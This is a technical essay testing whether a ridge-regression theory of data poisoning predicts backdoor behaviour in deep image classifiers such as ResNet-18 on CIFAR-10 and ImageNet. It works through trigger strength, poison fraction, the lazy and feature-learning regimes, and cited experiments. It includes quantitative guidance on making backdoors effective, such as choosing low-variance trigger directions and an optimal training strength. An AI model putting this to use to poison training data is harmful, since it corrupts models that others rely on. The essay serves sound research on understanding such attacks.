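# Does the linear theory of data poisoning hold for deep networks that learn their features?

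## Poisoning, fixed features and learned features

Data poisoning means corrupting part of a training set so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model err on inputs containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, but work as its owner expects on other inputs. Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017, and most research on it since has been experimental.

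An exact theory describes how a given amount of poison changes the answers of ridge regression, a simple linear method whose features stay fixed during training. A deep network adjusts its features as it trains, and the poisoned samples affect that adjustment. The formulas might therefore predict a deep network's behaviour well, badly, or only in its general pattern. To find out which, we need to define precisely what it means for features to stay fixed and agree on what would count as a successful prediction.

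### A backdoor in a picture classifier

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to distinguish two classes of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They poisoned 5% of the whole training set, so the poison fraction θ is 0.05. To poison a picture, they took it from one class (the source), added a pattern of 2×2 pixels (the trigger) in a corner, and gave it the label of the other class (the target). This changes a picture x to x + αv, where the unit vector v is the trigger's direction and α is its strength.

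The model predicts the target class when its output f(x) is positive. The attack success rate is the probability that f(x + αv) > 0 for a fresh picture x from the source class. Clean accuracy is the share of fresh pictures without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. A backdoor works when the attack success rate is high and clean accuracy has barely changed.

A classifier without a backdoor also makes mistakes, so the attack success rate starts above zero. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) reports that, on the handwritten digits 3 and 8, a linear model with a clean accuracy of 0.85 has an attack success rate of 0.15 under a weak attack. This is the model's ordinary error rate, so there is effectively no backdoor.

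A second source of confusion is that the trigger's strength, α, can differ between the training data and test time. A sticker on a stop sign can only be so large, but an attacker who edits training pictures can exaggerate it. Flynn and colleagues hold the test strength at 0.5 and vary the training strength, while Seddik and Seddik use one α for both. This choice affects the plot of attack success against α, so curves from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper sets the two strengths.

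### Ridge regression

Ridge regression starts from n training samples. Sample i has a list of p numbers zᵢ, its features, and a label yᵢ, here +1 or −1. The method looks for the weight vector β that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖².

The first term measures the misfit and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the balance. Setting the gradient to zero gives the answer in one line,

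β = (ZZᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ Zy/n,

where Z is the p × n matrix whose columns are the zᵢ. This is why exact results are possible at all. Poisoning alters Z and y in a known way, so Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, could put the altered versions into the formula and work out what happens to β.

Such a model need not be linear in its input x. The features can be any functions φ(x), provided that training does not change φ. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, gives the example of random features, where a network's first layer computes σ(wⱼ·x) for each neuron j. The function σ is nonlinear, and the weights wⱼ are drawn at random and then frozen. Training fits only the last layer, so the output is linear in the trained parameters even though it can depend on x in complicated ways. Because φ is fixed before the attacker's samples arrive, the poison can change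 only how much weight each feature gets.

### When a network behaves like a linear model

Now let the first layer train as well. Take N hidden neurons and write the output as

f(x) = (s/√N) Σⱼ bⱼ σ(wⱼ·x).

Here s is an overall scale, and the bⱼ are fixed signs, half of them +1 and half −1. If every neuron has a twin with the same initial weights and the opposite sign, the output starts at zero. Training moves each wⱼ to wⱼ + uⱼ, and a Taylor expansion in the movements uⱼ gives

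f(x) = (s/√N) Σⱼ bⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x) + (s/2√N) Σⱼ bⱼ σ″(wⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x)² + …

The first sum is linear in the uⱼ. The quantities that multiply them, (s/√N) bⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) x, depend only on the weights before training, so they are fixed features, as in ridge regression. For a d-dimensional input, there are Nd of them. In the lazy regime, the second sum stays negligible, and training this network by squared error amounts to least squares on these features. Once the second sum is no longer negligible, the slopes σ′ at the current weights differ from those at the start, so the features have changed in response to the data, including the poison. The network is then in the feature-learning regime, which many papers call the rich regime.

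The inner product of two inputs' gradient features is the neural tangent kernel. For this network it equals

K(x, x′) = (s²/N)(x·x′) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′).

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small gradient step on x′ changes the output at x. In the lazy regime, K keeps its initial value throughout training. The random initial weights therefore determine how much training on one poisoned picture raises the output at another triggered picture, before anyone has chosen a trigger. With feature learning, K changes during training, and triggered pictures may come to influence one another more strongly than they did at the start.

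### Output scale, initial weights and width

The same architecture can be in either regime, depending on the scale s. The labels are ±1, so training has to change the output by about one unit. The first sum is of order s times the movement of the weights, so a movement of about 1/s is enough to fit the labels. The second sum is then of order s × (1/s)², or 1/s. When s is large, both the movement and the second sum are small.

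Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this into a general criterion. For squared error, training is lazy when

(distance from the initial output to the labels) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is far below one, the derivatives being those of the output with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by s divides this quantity by s, provided that the initial output stays near zero. Larger initial weights do the same. In a network of q layers with rectified linear units (neurons that output max(0, input)) and no bias terms, multiplying all the initial weights by k multiplies the output by k^q, so doubling the weights of a two-layer network is like quadrupling s. In a small two-dimensional illustration the neurons of a network with small initial weights turned towards the three directions that had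 generated the data. With large initial weights the network fitted the same data almost without moving, and in a 100-dimensional version its test error was worse.

Chizat and colleagues also tried this on practical networks, using all ten classes of CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11 (an older convolutional design) reached a test accuracy of 89.7% in ordinary training and 61.7% when a very large scale forced it to be lazy. A widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Learned features don't account for all of that gap, because the lazy versions fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this poor fit to a badly conditioned linear problem, and they cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Still, the networks that performed well were far from their own linearisation, so we can't assume that a theory of fixed initial features describes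 them.

Width is the other control on how much features change. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compared two ways of scaling a shallow network as its width N grows. With output weights of size 1/√N, each hidden activation moves by about 1/√N during training, which goes to zero as N grows. The output still changes by an amount of order one, because it sums N of these movements, each multiplied by an output weight of size 1/√N. With output weights of size 1/N and a learning rate larger by a factor of N, each activation moves by an amount of order one at any width. Their general theorem shows that an infinitely wide network of any depth, if its training neither diverges nor leaves the output unchanged, either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

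The default settings of common software fall on the kernel side of that theorem, but this gives the linear theory only limited support. The theorem assumes infinite width, a number of training steps that does not grow with the width, and step sizes small enough for stability in that limit. Practical networks with default settings do learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) plausibly explains this by their finite width and by steps larger than the infinite-width analysis allows. The amount of data also matters. For Gaussian inputs, Montanari states a bound on the gap between the shallow network above and its linearisation. The leading term grows like n/(s√(Nd)), so the guarantee weakens as training samples are added at the same width. Real networks are lazy to different degrees, and the type of architecture alone is not enough to tell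 how lazy a network is.

The same lectures also show that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, kernel methods of this type can fit only the linear part of a target function when n is well below d². Fitting the quadratic part takes more samples. By contrast, a single trained neuron can learn a one-neuron target from roughly d log d samples. Photographs are far from evenly spread, so these thresholds don't apply directly to CIFAR-10. But they suggest that a wide lazy network may be little more than a linear classifier on the raw input, despite its nonlinear features.

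### Features and samples growing together

The ridge solution depends on the random draw of the training set. Exact formulas can be derived by letting the number of features p and the number of samples n both go to infinity while their ratio p/n approaches a constant c, the aspect ratio. In this limit, random fluctuations in quantities such as the attack success rate average out, and the limiting values depend on c, λ, θ, α and the statistics of the data.

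Classical statistics sends n to infinity with p fixed, which corresponds to c = 0 and leaves out a source of noise in the fitted model. If the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, there is no poison, and λ is close to zero, a perfect model would output zero everywhere. For c below one, Granziol and Flynn's formula instead gives the fitted model an output variance of c/(1 − c) on new inputs. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they take c ≈ 0.013, so the variance is also about 0.013. At c = ½ it equals 1, the same as the variance of the labels. Flynn and colleagues attribute one of their odder findings, that clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger, to this noise. An analysis with n far above p would miss the effect.

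It is unclear what p should be for a deep network. The random-features version of the two-layer network has p = N and the linearised version has p = Nd, so the same network on the same data has two aspect ratios that differ by a factor of d. Neither count is obviously right when the features change during training.

### Four senses of "the theory transfers"

The claim that results for ridge regression hold for deep networks can mean at least four things, some much stronger than others.

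The weakest evidence for the theory is agreement on the direction of a trend, such as the attack success rate rising with θ in both the formula and the network. Almost any account of poisoning would predict that. Agreement on an unexpected trend is stronger evidence. Flynn and colleagues found that clean accuracy in their ResNet-18 rises with the strength of the training trigger, which their theory predicts and few other accounts would.

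A stricter test is whether the theory predicts the shape of a curve, such as a peak at a finite trigger strength or a steep rise followed by a plateau. Granziol and Flynn report "strong qualitative agreement" between their formula and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs, with both showing a steep rise and then a plateau. But a success rate cannot exceed one, so most theories would predict a rise that flattens out.

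The third sense concerns the exponent of a scaling law. The budget curve is the smallest trigger strength α that reaches a given attack success rate, as a function of θ. In the linear theory it follows α ∝ θ^(−1/2), so cutting the number of poisoned samples a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. Seddik and Seddik argue that feature learning changes the exponent to −1/4, in which case the trigger would need to be only about 3.2 times as strong. The exponent is a good test because constant factors don't change it. For example, Seddik and Seddik count poison as a share of one class, which is twice θ when the classes are equal, but this doesn't affect the exponent. The exponent can also distinguish regimes whose attack success curves have the same shape. In their model, when poison is rare and triggers are strong, attack success depends on θα² without feature learning and on θα⁴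 with it, through saturating functions of the same form. If α is fixed and θ varies, attack success rises steeply and then plateaus in both regimes, so such an experiment cannot tell them apart, however closely its curve matches the theory's.

The most demanding kind of agreement is numerical, where the formula predicts the network's actual attack success rate from θ, α, λ, c and the statistics of the data. Agreement at a single setting might be luck, but agreement across a range of settings would imply the three weaker kinds. Flynn and colleagues come close to this for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, where curves calculated for Gaussian data closely follow the measured ones. But logistic regression has fixed features, so this match supports the Gaussian assumption without testing whether the theory extends to deep networks.

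## What ridge regression predicts about poisoning

### One coordinate

Most of the linear theory's predictions follow from a single weight. Let w be the extra weight that a linear model puts on the trigger direction v when its training set includes poison. Let t be an input's coordinate along v, which has mean zero and variance s² in clean data. In a poisoned sample, the coordinate is t + α and the false label is r above the prediction of a model trained only on clean data. If that clean model correctly outputs −1 for the source class, the false label +1 gives r = 2. If it outputs 0 for everything, r = 1.

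Suppose that training changes only w, and that t is uncorrelated with the clean model's errors. Up to a constant, the ridge objective is then

w²s² + θ(r − wα)² + λw².

The first term is the extra misfit that w causes through the ordinary variation of t. The second is the remaining misfit on the poisoned samples, and the third is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = rθα/(θα² + s² + λ). Adding the trigger to a test input raises the output by αw, so

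shift = r · θα²/(θα² + s² + λ).

Poison contributes θα² to the average squared coordinate along v, clean data contribute s², and the penalty acts like extra clean variance. The fraction is the poison's share of this total, and the shift is that share times the gap r.

The shift depends on the poison fraction θ and the trigger strength α only through θα², so halving the strength reduces the shift as much as removing three quarters of the poisoned samples. While θα² is far below s² + λ, the shift grows in proportion to θ. It reaches half of r when θα² = s² + λ and then levels off, since a shift of r is enough to fit the false labels. With s² = 1, no penalty and α = 10, the shift is 9% of r at θ = 0.001, 50% at θ = 0.01 and 91% at θ = 0.1.

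The formula also covers a trigger placed where clean data never vary, such as a corner that is black in every picture. Then s² = 0, and without a penalty the shift equals r however small θ is. The clean data don't constrain the new weight, so in principle one poisoned sample is enough. Granziol and Flynn solve a similar case exactly, where the trigger adds a new feature to a least-squares problem. On MNIST, their predicted weight changes closely match those from retraining.

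In practice, training may stop before the weight gets that far. Granziol and Flynn also trained softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, on MNIST after adding a small cross to the corner of 10% of the digits other than 0 and relabelling those digits as 0. Test accuracy fell only from 88.24% to 87.75%. The trigger worked on 79.8% of the test digits that the clean and poisoned models both classified correctly. Training lasted ten passes at a low and falling learning rate, which may be why the trigger didn't work more often.

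This derivation leaves out how other weights respond to the poison, and the random errors that all the weights have when a model is fitted to a finite sample. Those errors determine whether a given shift is enough to change the predicted class. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) keeps the problem tractable for its ridge estimator by assigning each sample to a single coordinate. Granziol and Flynn instead let all the coordinates interact and use random matrix theory.

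### Many features at once

Each of the n samples has p features, which are independent standard normal variables. Half the samples are labelled +1 and half −1, and the labels are unrelated to the inputs. The attacker takes θn of the samples labelled −1, adds αv to each and changes the label to +1. The regression can therefore learn only the poison and noise. The quantity of interest is the output β·(x₀ + αv) for a fresh input x₀, with the same α as in training.

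Let X be the clean p × n data matrix. The poisoned matrix is

Z = X + α√(θn) v uᵀ,

where u is a vector of length n with entries 1/√(θn) for poisoned samples and 0 for the rest. Every poisoned column receives the same vector αv, so the change has rank one whether the attacker poisons ten samples or ten thousand. This is what makes the problem solvable. It also limits how far the result extends, even among models with fixed features. If the features φ(x) are nonlinear, the displacement φ(x + αv) − φ(x) differs from one picture to the next, and the change no longer has rank one.

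The ridge solution needs the inverse of ZZᵀ/n + λI. Multiplying out gives

ZZᵀ/n = XXᵀ/n + α√(θ/n)(Xu vᵀ + v uᵀXᵀ) + θα² vvᵀ.

The last term is the average squared trigger from the one-coordinate derivation. The two middle terms come from the poisoned samples' own random features, and they don't vanish when p is comparable to n. Altogether the poison adds three rank-one terms, which can be written as UVᵀ with U and V of size p × 3. With A = XXᵀ/n + λI, the Woodbury formula states that

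(A + UVᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹U(I + VᵀA⁻¹U)⁻¹VᵀA⁻¹.

The only new matrix to invert on the right-hand side is 3 × 3. The other inverse, A⁻¹, depends only on the clean data.

We can then approximate A⁻¹ using random matrix theory. As n and p grow with p/n → c, the distribution of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Let m be the average of 1/(eigenvalue + λ) under that law. For large n and p, we can replace A⁻¹ by m times the identity when it acts on fixed directions, and the entries of the 3 × 3 matrix converge to constants. The poisoned inverse equals the clean one in every fixed direction perpendicular to v. Along v it is smaller by a factor of 1 + θα²(1 − λm), and this factor produces the saturation.

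After training, β is fixed and x₀ is a fresh normal vector, so β·x₀ is normal with variance ‖β‖². Both β·v and ‖β‖² converge to constants. The output on triggered inputs therefore has a limiting normal distribution with mean M and variance V, and the attack success rate is Φ(M/√V), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The quadratic equation for m, which is λcm² + (1 − c + λ)m − 1 = 0, reduces the mean to the form

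M = θα²/(θα² + 1 + λ′), with λ′ = λ(1 + cm).

This is the one-coordinate formula with s² = 1, r = 1 and a larger penalty λ′ in place of λ.

The paper's version of May 2025 has twice this mean. That can't be right for its set-up, because a clean model of pure noise predicts 0 on average and the false label is +1, so the gap is 1. The paper's own variance supports the smaller value. In the limit of no penalty, with c below one, the published expression can be rearranged into

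V = θ²α²/(1 + θα²)² + (c/(1 − c)) · (1 − θ²α²/(1 + θα²)).

The first term is the square of the weight on the trigger for r = 1. If the mean were twice as large, this term would have to be four times as large. The error doesn't change the dependence on θα², but it changes the predicted success rates considerably.

### What c and λ do

For α = 10 and θ = 0.01, θα² equals 1, and the mean output is 0.5 when the penalty is negligible. A trigger of this strength shifts the input by ten standard deviations along v. It is about a third as long as the input itself, since an input with 784 independent standard normal features has a typical length of 28.

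With c = 0.5, the variance is 0.9975 and the attack success rate is Φ(0.50), or 69%. The baseline is 50%, since a model of pure noise gives a positive output half the time. (With the doubled mean, the success rate would have been 84%.) With the MNIST value, c = 0.013, the same poison produces the same mean, but the variance is only 0.0156, so the success rate is Φ(4.0) and the attack fails about three times in 100,000. With a tenth of the poison, θ = 0.001, the success rate is 54% for c = 0.5 and 79% for c = 0.013.

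The aspect ratio therefore matters mainly through the noise. At c = 0.5 and small θ, the success rate reaches only about 84% even with unlimited trigger strength, because the mean can't exceed 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. The noise also determines how visible the backdoor is in the weights. For α = 10 and θ = 0.01, the trigger direction accounts for about 17% of the squared length of β at c = 0.013, but only about 0.25% at c = 0.5. This affects detection because Granziol and Flynn look for the trigger in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is proportional to β in a linear model.

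When there are more features than samples, c also affects the mean. As λ goes to zero, λ′ goes to zero if c is below one, but to c − 1 if c is above one. In the second case, the mean tends to θα²/(θα² + c). At c = 10, the mean in our example would fall from 0.5 to 1/11, even without an explicit penalty. For a deep network, it is unsettled what p should be, and the choice would change the predicted mean as well as the noise.

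A larger penalty λ always reduces the weight on the trigger, but Granziol and Flynn find no general rule for how it affects the attack's success rate. Around c = 0.013 and θ = 0.01, a larger penalty tends to help the attack. The penalty shrinks weights least in directions where the training data are most spread out, and the poison has added spread along v. With θα² = 1 and very small c, raising λ from 0 to 1 cuts the trigger weight by a third but halves the noise in the other weights, so the trigger changes the predicted class more reliably.

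These formulas also give the budget curve. At c = 0.013 with no penalty, a 90% success rate requires a strength α of about 4.3 when the poisoned fraction θ is 0.01, and about 41.5 when θ is 0.0001. Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore raises the required strength by a factor of 9.7. The scaling α ∝ θ^(−1/2), which would give a factor of exactly ten, holds in the limit of small θ, where the trigger contributes negligibly to the variance.

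### Adding real classes

Because the labels in this model are unrelated to the clean inputs, poisoning cannot lower its clean accuracy. Flynn and colleagues remove that restriction by placing the two classes at centres +μ and −μ. They give both classes the same covariance matrix Σ and allow any strictly convex loss, including the logistic loss. Their main assumption about the trigger v is that it is nearly perpendicular to μ and stays so when μ is repeatedly multiplied by Σ. A randomly chosen direction satisfies this in high dimensions, and a small patch in a corner should come close, but a trigger that resembles the target class would not satisfy it.

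For squared loss they obtain closed formulas. Let

G = μᵀ(Σ + λ′I)⁻¹μ

measure how well the features separate the classes. The effective penalty λ′ now depends on Σ as well as on λ and c, but not on the poison. For small θ, and with v an eigenvector of Σ with variance s², their expression for the mean weight on the trigger becomes

w = rθα/(θα² + s² + λ′), with r = (1 + 2G)/(1 + G).

The one-coordinate formula stays the same, and r can be checked independently. A model trained on clean data gives an average output of −G/(1 + G) for the source class. The gap between this output and the false label +1 is 1 + G/(1 + G), which matches the r above. This gap equals 1 when the classes are indistinguishable and approaches 2 when they are perfectly separated, so a factor of 2 would be correct for an almost perfect classifier but not for one trained on noise.

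An attack must now overcome the model's correct answer. Write h for the average output on the target class, so that the source class averages −h, and α_test for the trigger strength at test time. The attack success rate is

Φ((α_test·w − h)/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the output. To pass 50%, the shift has to exceed h. If the test strength equals the training strength and θ is small, this happens at

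θα² = (s² + λ′) · G/(1 + G).

The right-hand side never exceeds s² + λ′, so separating the classes better makes the backdoor harder to install only up to a point. The model's confidence in its correct answers grows, but so does the gap r, which pushes the trigger weight up.

### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

The most surprising prediction by Flynn and colleagues is that attack success peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. The one-coordinate formula contains the reason. Hold the test strength fixed, and the shift is α_test times the weight w. As a function of the training strength α, that weight is proportional to

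α/(θα² + s² + λ).

It rises while α is small and falls roughly like 1/α when α is large. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at

α² = (s² + λ)/θ.

With s² = 1 and a negligible penalty, the peak lies at α = 10 for θ = 0.01 and at about 4.5 for θ = 0.05.

Past the peak, a smaller weight is enough to fit the poisoned samples, since the model only needs αw to be close to r. A larger weight would overshoot the false labels and add error on clean data. If the test trigger stays the same size while the training trigger grows, its effect shrinks with the weight. At the peak, θα² = s² + λ, so the weight on the trigger closes exactly half the gap to the false labels on the poisoned training samples.

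The following values are for θ = 0.01, s² = 1, r = 1 and no penalty.

| Training strength α | Weight on the trigger | Shift, test strength equal to α | Shift, test strength fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Both shift columns describe the same trained models. Granziol and Flynn match the test trigger to the training trigger, and the mean output rises with α and levels off. Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed, and the mean output rises and then falls. The two results are consistent. The linear theory predicts no peak when the triggers match, so an experiment with matched triggers that finds none is not evidence against the peak it predicts when the test trigger is fixed.

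A fixed test trigger suits physical attacks such as the sticker on a stop sign. An attacker who can edit files before training and at test time may use the same pattern for both.

The exponent of the budget curve is the same under both conventions. Suppose that the attacker always picks the best training strength. The largest possible weight is r√θ/(2√(s² + λ)), so a shift of size S requires a test strength of

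α_test = 2S√(s² + λ)/(r√θ).

The required strength again grows as θ^(−1/2). Optimising the attack changes only the constant, and never increases it. For a shift of 0.9r, the matched attack needs a strength of 3√((s² + λ)/θ), while the optimised one needs 1.8√((s² + λ)/θ). For a shift of 0.5r, both need the same strength.

For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight has exactly one peak. For other convex losses, they use a 2021 theorem by Loureiro and colleagues, which replaces the fitted weight vector with a normally distributed vector described by five numbers, found by solving a set of equations. They show that the weight is largest at some finite α and eventually falls to zero, but not that there is only one peak. For logistic loss, the weight falls at least as fast as (log α)/α. The loss is nearly flat for a sample that the model already classifies with great confidence,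 so a poisoned sample far on the target side hardly affects training any more.

Once real classes are present, more poison increases the trigger weight at moderate strengths but can reduce it at very large ones. At very large strengths, the poison also makes the model fit the true classes less well, which narrows the gap r between its predictions and the false labels. For G = 1, s² + λ′ = 1 and θ = 0.05, this reversal begins only at a strength of about 47, roughly ten times the strength at which the weight peaks.

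### Why clean accuracy rises with trigger strength

A poisoned sample with a very weak trigger is practically an ordinary source picture with the wrong label. It pulls the model away from the true distinction between the classes. For squared loss, the average output h on the target class is then

(1 − 2θ) · G/(1 + G),

where the 2θ arises because each false label removes a correct sample and adds a contradictory one. With a very strong trigger, the model fits the false labels through the trigger direction and the contradiction largely disappears. The output approaches

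(1 − θ)G/(1 + (1 − θ)G),

which is close to what the model would give if someone had simply removed the poisoned samples. Flynn and colleagues prove that, to leading order, h increases steadily between these two limits. For G = 1 and θ = 0.05 it goes from 0.45 to 0.487, against 0.5 without poison. So poisoning still weakens the model's response to the true classes, and a stronger trigger only reduces the damage.

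A larger h does not automatically mean higher accuracy. Doubling all the weights of a classifier doubles h but changes none of its decisions. Accuracy depends on h/σ, and if μ is an eigenvector of Σ with variance s_μ², and the small contribution of the trigger is left out,

σ² = s_μ²h²/‖μ‖² + ζ.

The first term grows with h² and cancels in the ratio. The second, ζ, is the noise from fitting p weights to n samples. Clean accuracy differs between the weak-trigger and strong-trigger limits only because of ζ, since a larger h is less affected by this noise. If s_μ² = ‖μ‖² = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the rise in h from 0.45 to 0.487 raises accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9%.

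When Flynn and colleagues put the measured class means and covariance of two CIFAR-10 classes into their equations, with θ = 0.05 and c ≈ 0.32, the noise ζ accounted for a substantial 19.7% of the output variance. The trigger direction accounted for less than 0.5%, which justifies leaving the trigger out of σ². They prove less for losses other than squared loss. For these, they show that with unlimited data, the poisoned model approaches one trained without the poisoned samples as α grows. An argument about a single gradient step indicates that h should rise as this happens, but they don't prove that it rises steadily across all intermediate strengths.

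### The most damaging direction

The remaining prediction is that, at a fixed strength, a trigger works best in the direction where clean inputs vary least. The weight w decreases as the clean variance s² increases, because a weight along a high-variance direction causes large errors on clean inputs. The attacker's best direction is therefore the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. With θ = 0.01, α = 1 and no penalty, the shift is 1% of r in a direction with s² = 1 and 50% of r in one with s² = 0.01. Lower variance also raises the peak weight and moves the peak to a smaller training strength, so comparisons between directions depend on the strength used.

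The penalty limits this advantage. Once s² is well below λ′, the denominator is essentially θα² + λ′, and choosing a direction with even less variance helps the attacker almost not at all. Flynn and colleagues prove the result about directions for squared loss, assuming the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the class signal. They support it with numerical experiments for logistic regression on CIFAR-10.

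## The view that the linear theory carries over

Granziol, Flynn and their co-authors derived the ridge formulas for models with fixed features, then looked for the same behaviour in deep networks and found much of it. Flynn and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their experiments show "universality well beyond our convex theoretical setting". On this view, poison affects deep networks and ridge regression for the same reasons. The linear theory should then predict how attack success and clean accuracy change with the amount and strength of the poison, even if it gets the exact percentages wrong.

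### Why learned features might not matter

Some of the theory's predictions depend more on the loss than on the model. One is that attack success declines when the training trigger becomes too strong. In logistic regression, a poisoned sample with a very strong trigger soon stops affecting training, because the loss is nearly flat once the model assigns a high probability to the sample's label. Deep classifiers normally use similar losses, so the same should happen whether or not their features change during training.

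For a deep network, though, the argument is incomplete. It explains why training stops increasing the response to the strong trigger, but attack success depends on the response to a weaker one at test time. When the trigger is at half its training strength, a linear model responds half as strongly, but a deep network might respond fully or not at all, and the loss doesn't determine which.

A linear theory applies by construction to very wide networks in the lazy regime, but its practical value depends on whether calculations with the neural tangent kernel are still useful for networks of ordinary width. Hayase and Oh tested this in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022). They used the kernel to approximate how a network would respond to different poisoned samples, then trained real networks on the samples chosen this way. The networks were a WideResNet-34 and a ConvNeXt,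 both convolutional, and the data were subsets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one comparison, the attack reached a 90% success rate with a tenth as many poisoned samples as the baseline attack needed.

So the kernel worked well for distinguishing effective poison from ineffective poison, even in finite networks. This is easier than predicting the attack success rate, because a kernel that overestimated every attack's success by the same factor would still rank the samples in the same order.

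Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, later derived a formula for the size of the effect. He treats kernel ridge regression, in which a kernel function replaces the inner products of features, as "an exact model of wide neural networks". If m poisoned samples with the false label y lie close together, they shift the output on a triggered test input by

k₀ · y · m/(nλ + km).

Here k is the kernel value between two poisoned samples, and k₀ is the value between a poisoned sample and the test input. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n replaces m with the poison fraction θ. For a linear kernel and a trigger that dominates the input, k is approximately α², and the result is the one-coordinate ridge formula without the clean variance, because Granziol assumes that interactions with clean samples are negligible. A lazy network should therefore show the same proportional rise and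 the same plateau as ridge regression.

"Exact" is too strong, since Yang and Hu showed that some infinitely wide networks learn features. Granziol's own results are also evidence against fixed features. To justify treating the poisoned samples as a tight cluster, he examined a network trained on CIFAR-10 with θ = 0.01. In pixel space, poisoned pictures overlapped with clean pictures of the same original class. In the network's last hidden layer, the poisoned pictures had moved towards the average of the target class. Training produced that clustering, so it can't justify assuming that the kernel stays as it was before training.

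### Three trends in a ResNet-18

The most detailed test on a deep network is the ResNet-18 experiment by Flynn and colleagues. The source class was airplanes and the target class was automobiles. The training set had about 9,600 pictures, of which about 480 were poisoned, or a tenth of the airplanes. The trigger added the same amount to each of the three colour values in four pixels. At the test strength of 0.5, each value rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which faintly brightened one corner of the picture. Flynn and colleagues tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and repeated the experiment with 25 random splits into training and test pictures.

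Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell. In separate runs, Flynn and colleagues held both strengths at 0.5 and used 20 eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix as trigger directions. The attack worked best in directions where clean pictures vary least. All three trends match the theory, but Flynn's team describes the match as only qualitative. They overlay theoretical curves on their logistic regression results but not on their ResNet-18 results.

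The rise in clean accuracy is not very specific to the linear theory. As in ridge regression, a visible trigger lets the network fit the false labels with less damage to its answers on clean airplanes. This explanation doesn't require a formula, and it would apply to almost any model that can detect the trigger.

The linear theory also explains the rise as an effect of sampling noise, whose size depends on c. Counting pixels gives c = 0.32, as for the linear classifier, but counting the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 would give a value above 1,000. Flynn and colleagues calculated curves for c between 0.2 and 1.1. In every case, the weight on the trigger peaked and the response to the true classes rose, so the directions of the trends are fairly robust to the choice of c, although the range ends far below 1,000.

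A peak in attack success is harder to explain without the theory, but a nonlinear network could produce one in another way. The network might learn a detector that switches on at half the strength of the training trigger. Very weak training triggers would then produce no usable detector, and training triggers stronger than 1 would produce a detector that a test trigger of 0.5 can't activate. Attack success would again rise and then fall as the training trigger got stronger.

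These two explanations differ on where the peak should be. If the network learns such a detector, the peak should move in proportion to the test strength, whereas in the linear theory it should hardly move. For example, with G = 1, θ = 0.05, s² = 0.05, ζ = 0.1 and a negligible penalty, raising the test strength from 0.25 to 1 moves the linear theory's peak only from about 0.96 to 0.98. Flynn and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 runs at other test strengths to check that the shape of the curve didn't depend on the choice of 0.5, but they don't discuss how the position of the peak compares with the theory's prediction.

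The theory also predicts the position itself. For squared loss, the peak is at approximately

α² = 1/(θ · vᵀ(Σ + λ′I)⁻¹v).

When the penalty is small, 1/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is the part of the variance along the trigger direction that can't be predicted from the rest of the picture. It can be small for a corner patch, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. At θ = 0.05, a peak falls below 1.5 only if this leftover variance is below about 0.11. The formula also implies that cutting the amount of poison, θ, to a quarter should double the strength at which attack success peaks. The experiment can't test this, because all the ResNet-18 runs used θ = 0.05.

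The result on trigger directions may be the best evidence for the linear theory. The theory ranks directions by their variance in raw pixels, and that ranking could easily have been lost in a ResNet-18, which passes the pixels through many layers of learned filters. But the trend might come partly from the architecture, because the low-variance directions of photographs are mostly fine, rapidly alternating patterns, which small convolutional filters are well suited to detecting. A numerical comparison would help here too. With θ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the ridge formula gives half the maximum shift in directions where s² + λ′ is 0.0125, and it predicts that the attack weakens steadily above that value.

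### Attack success and the poison fraction

Granziol and Flynn varied the amount of poison instead. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and plotted attack success against θ for triggers of different sizes, alongside ridge curves for two trigger strengths. Both the networks' results and the ridge formula show attack success rising steeply with θ and then levelling off.

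The heights of these curves aren't comparable. The ridge model has two classes and a 50% baseline, so poison can add at most 50 percentage points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a trigger would almost never produce the target class without a backdoor. The published ridge formula mistakenly doubles the mean, which raises the predicted success rate. The curve still rises and flattens, so comparing shapes would not have revealed the error.

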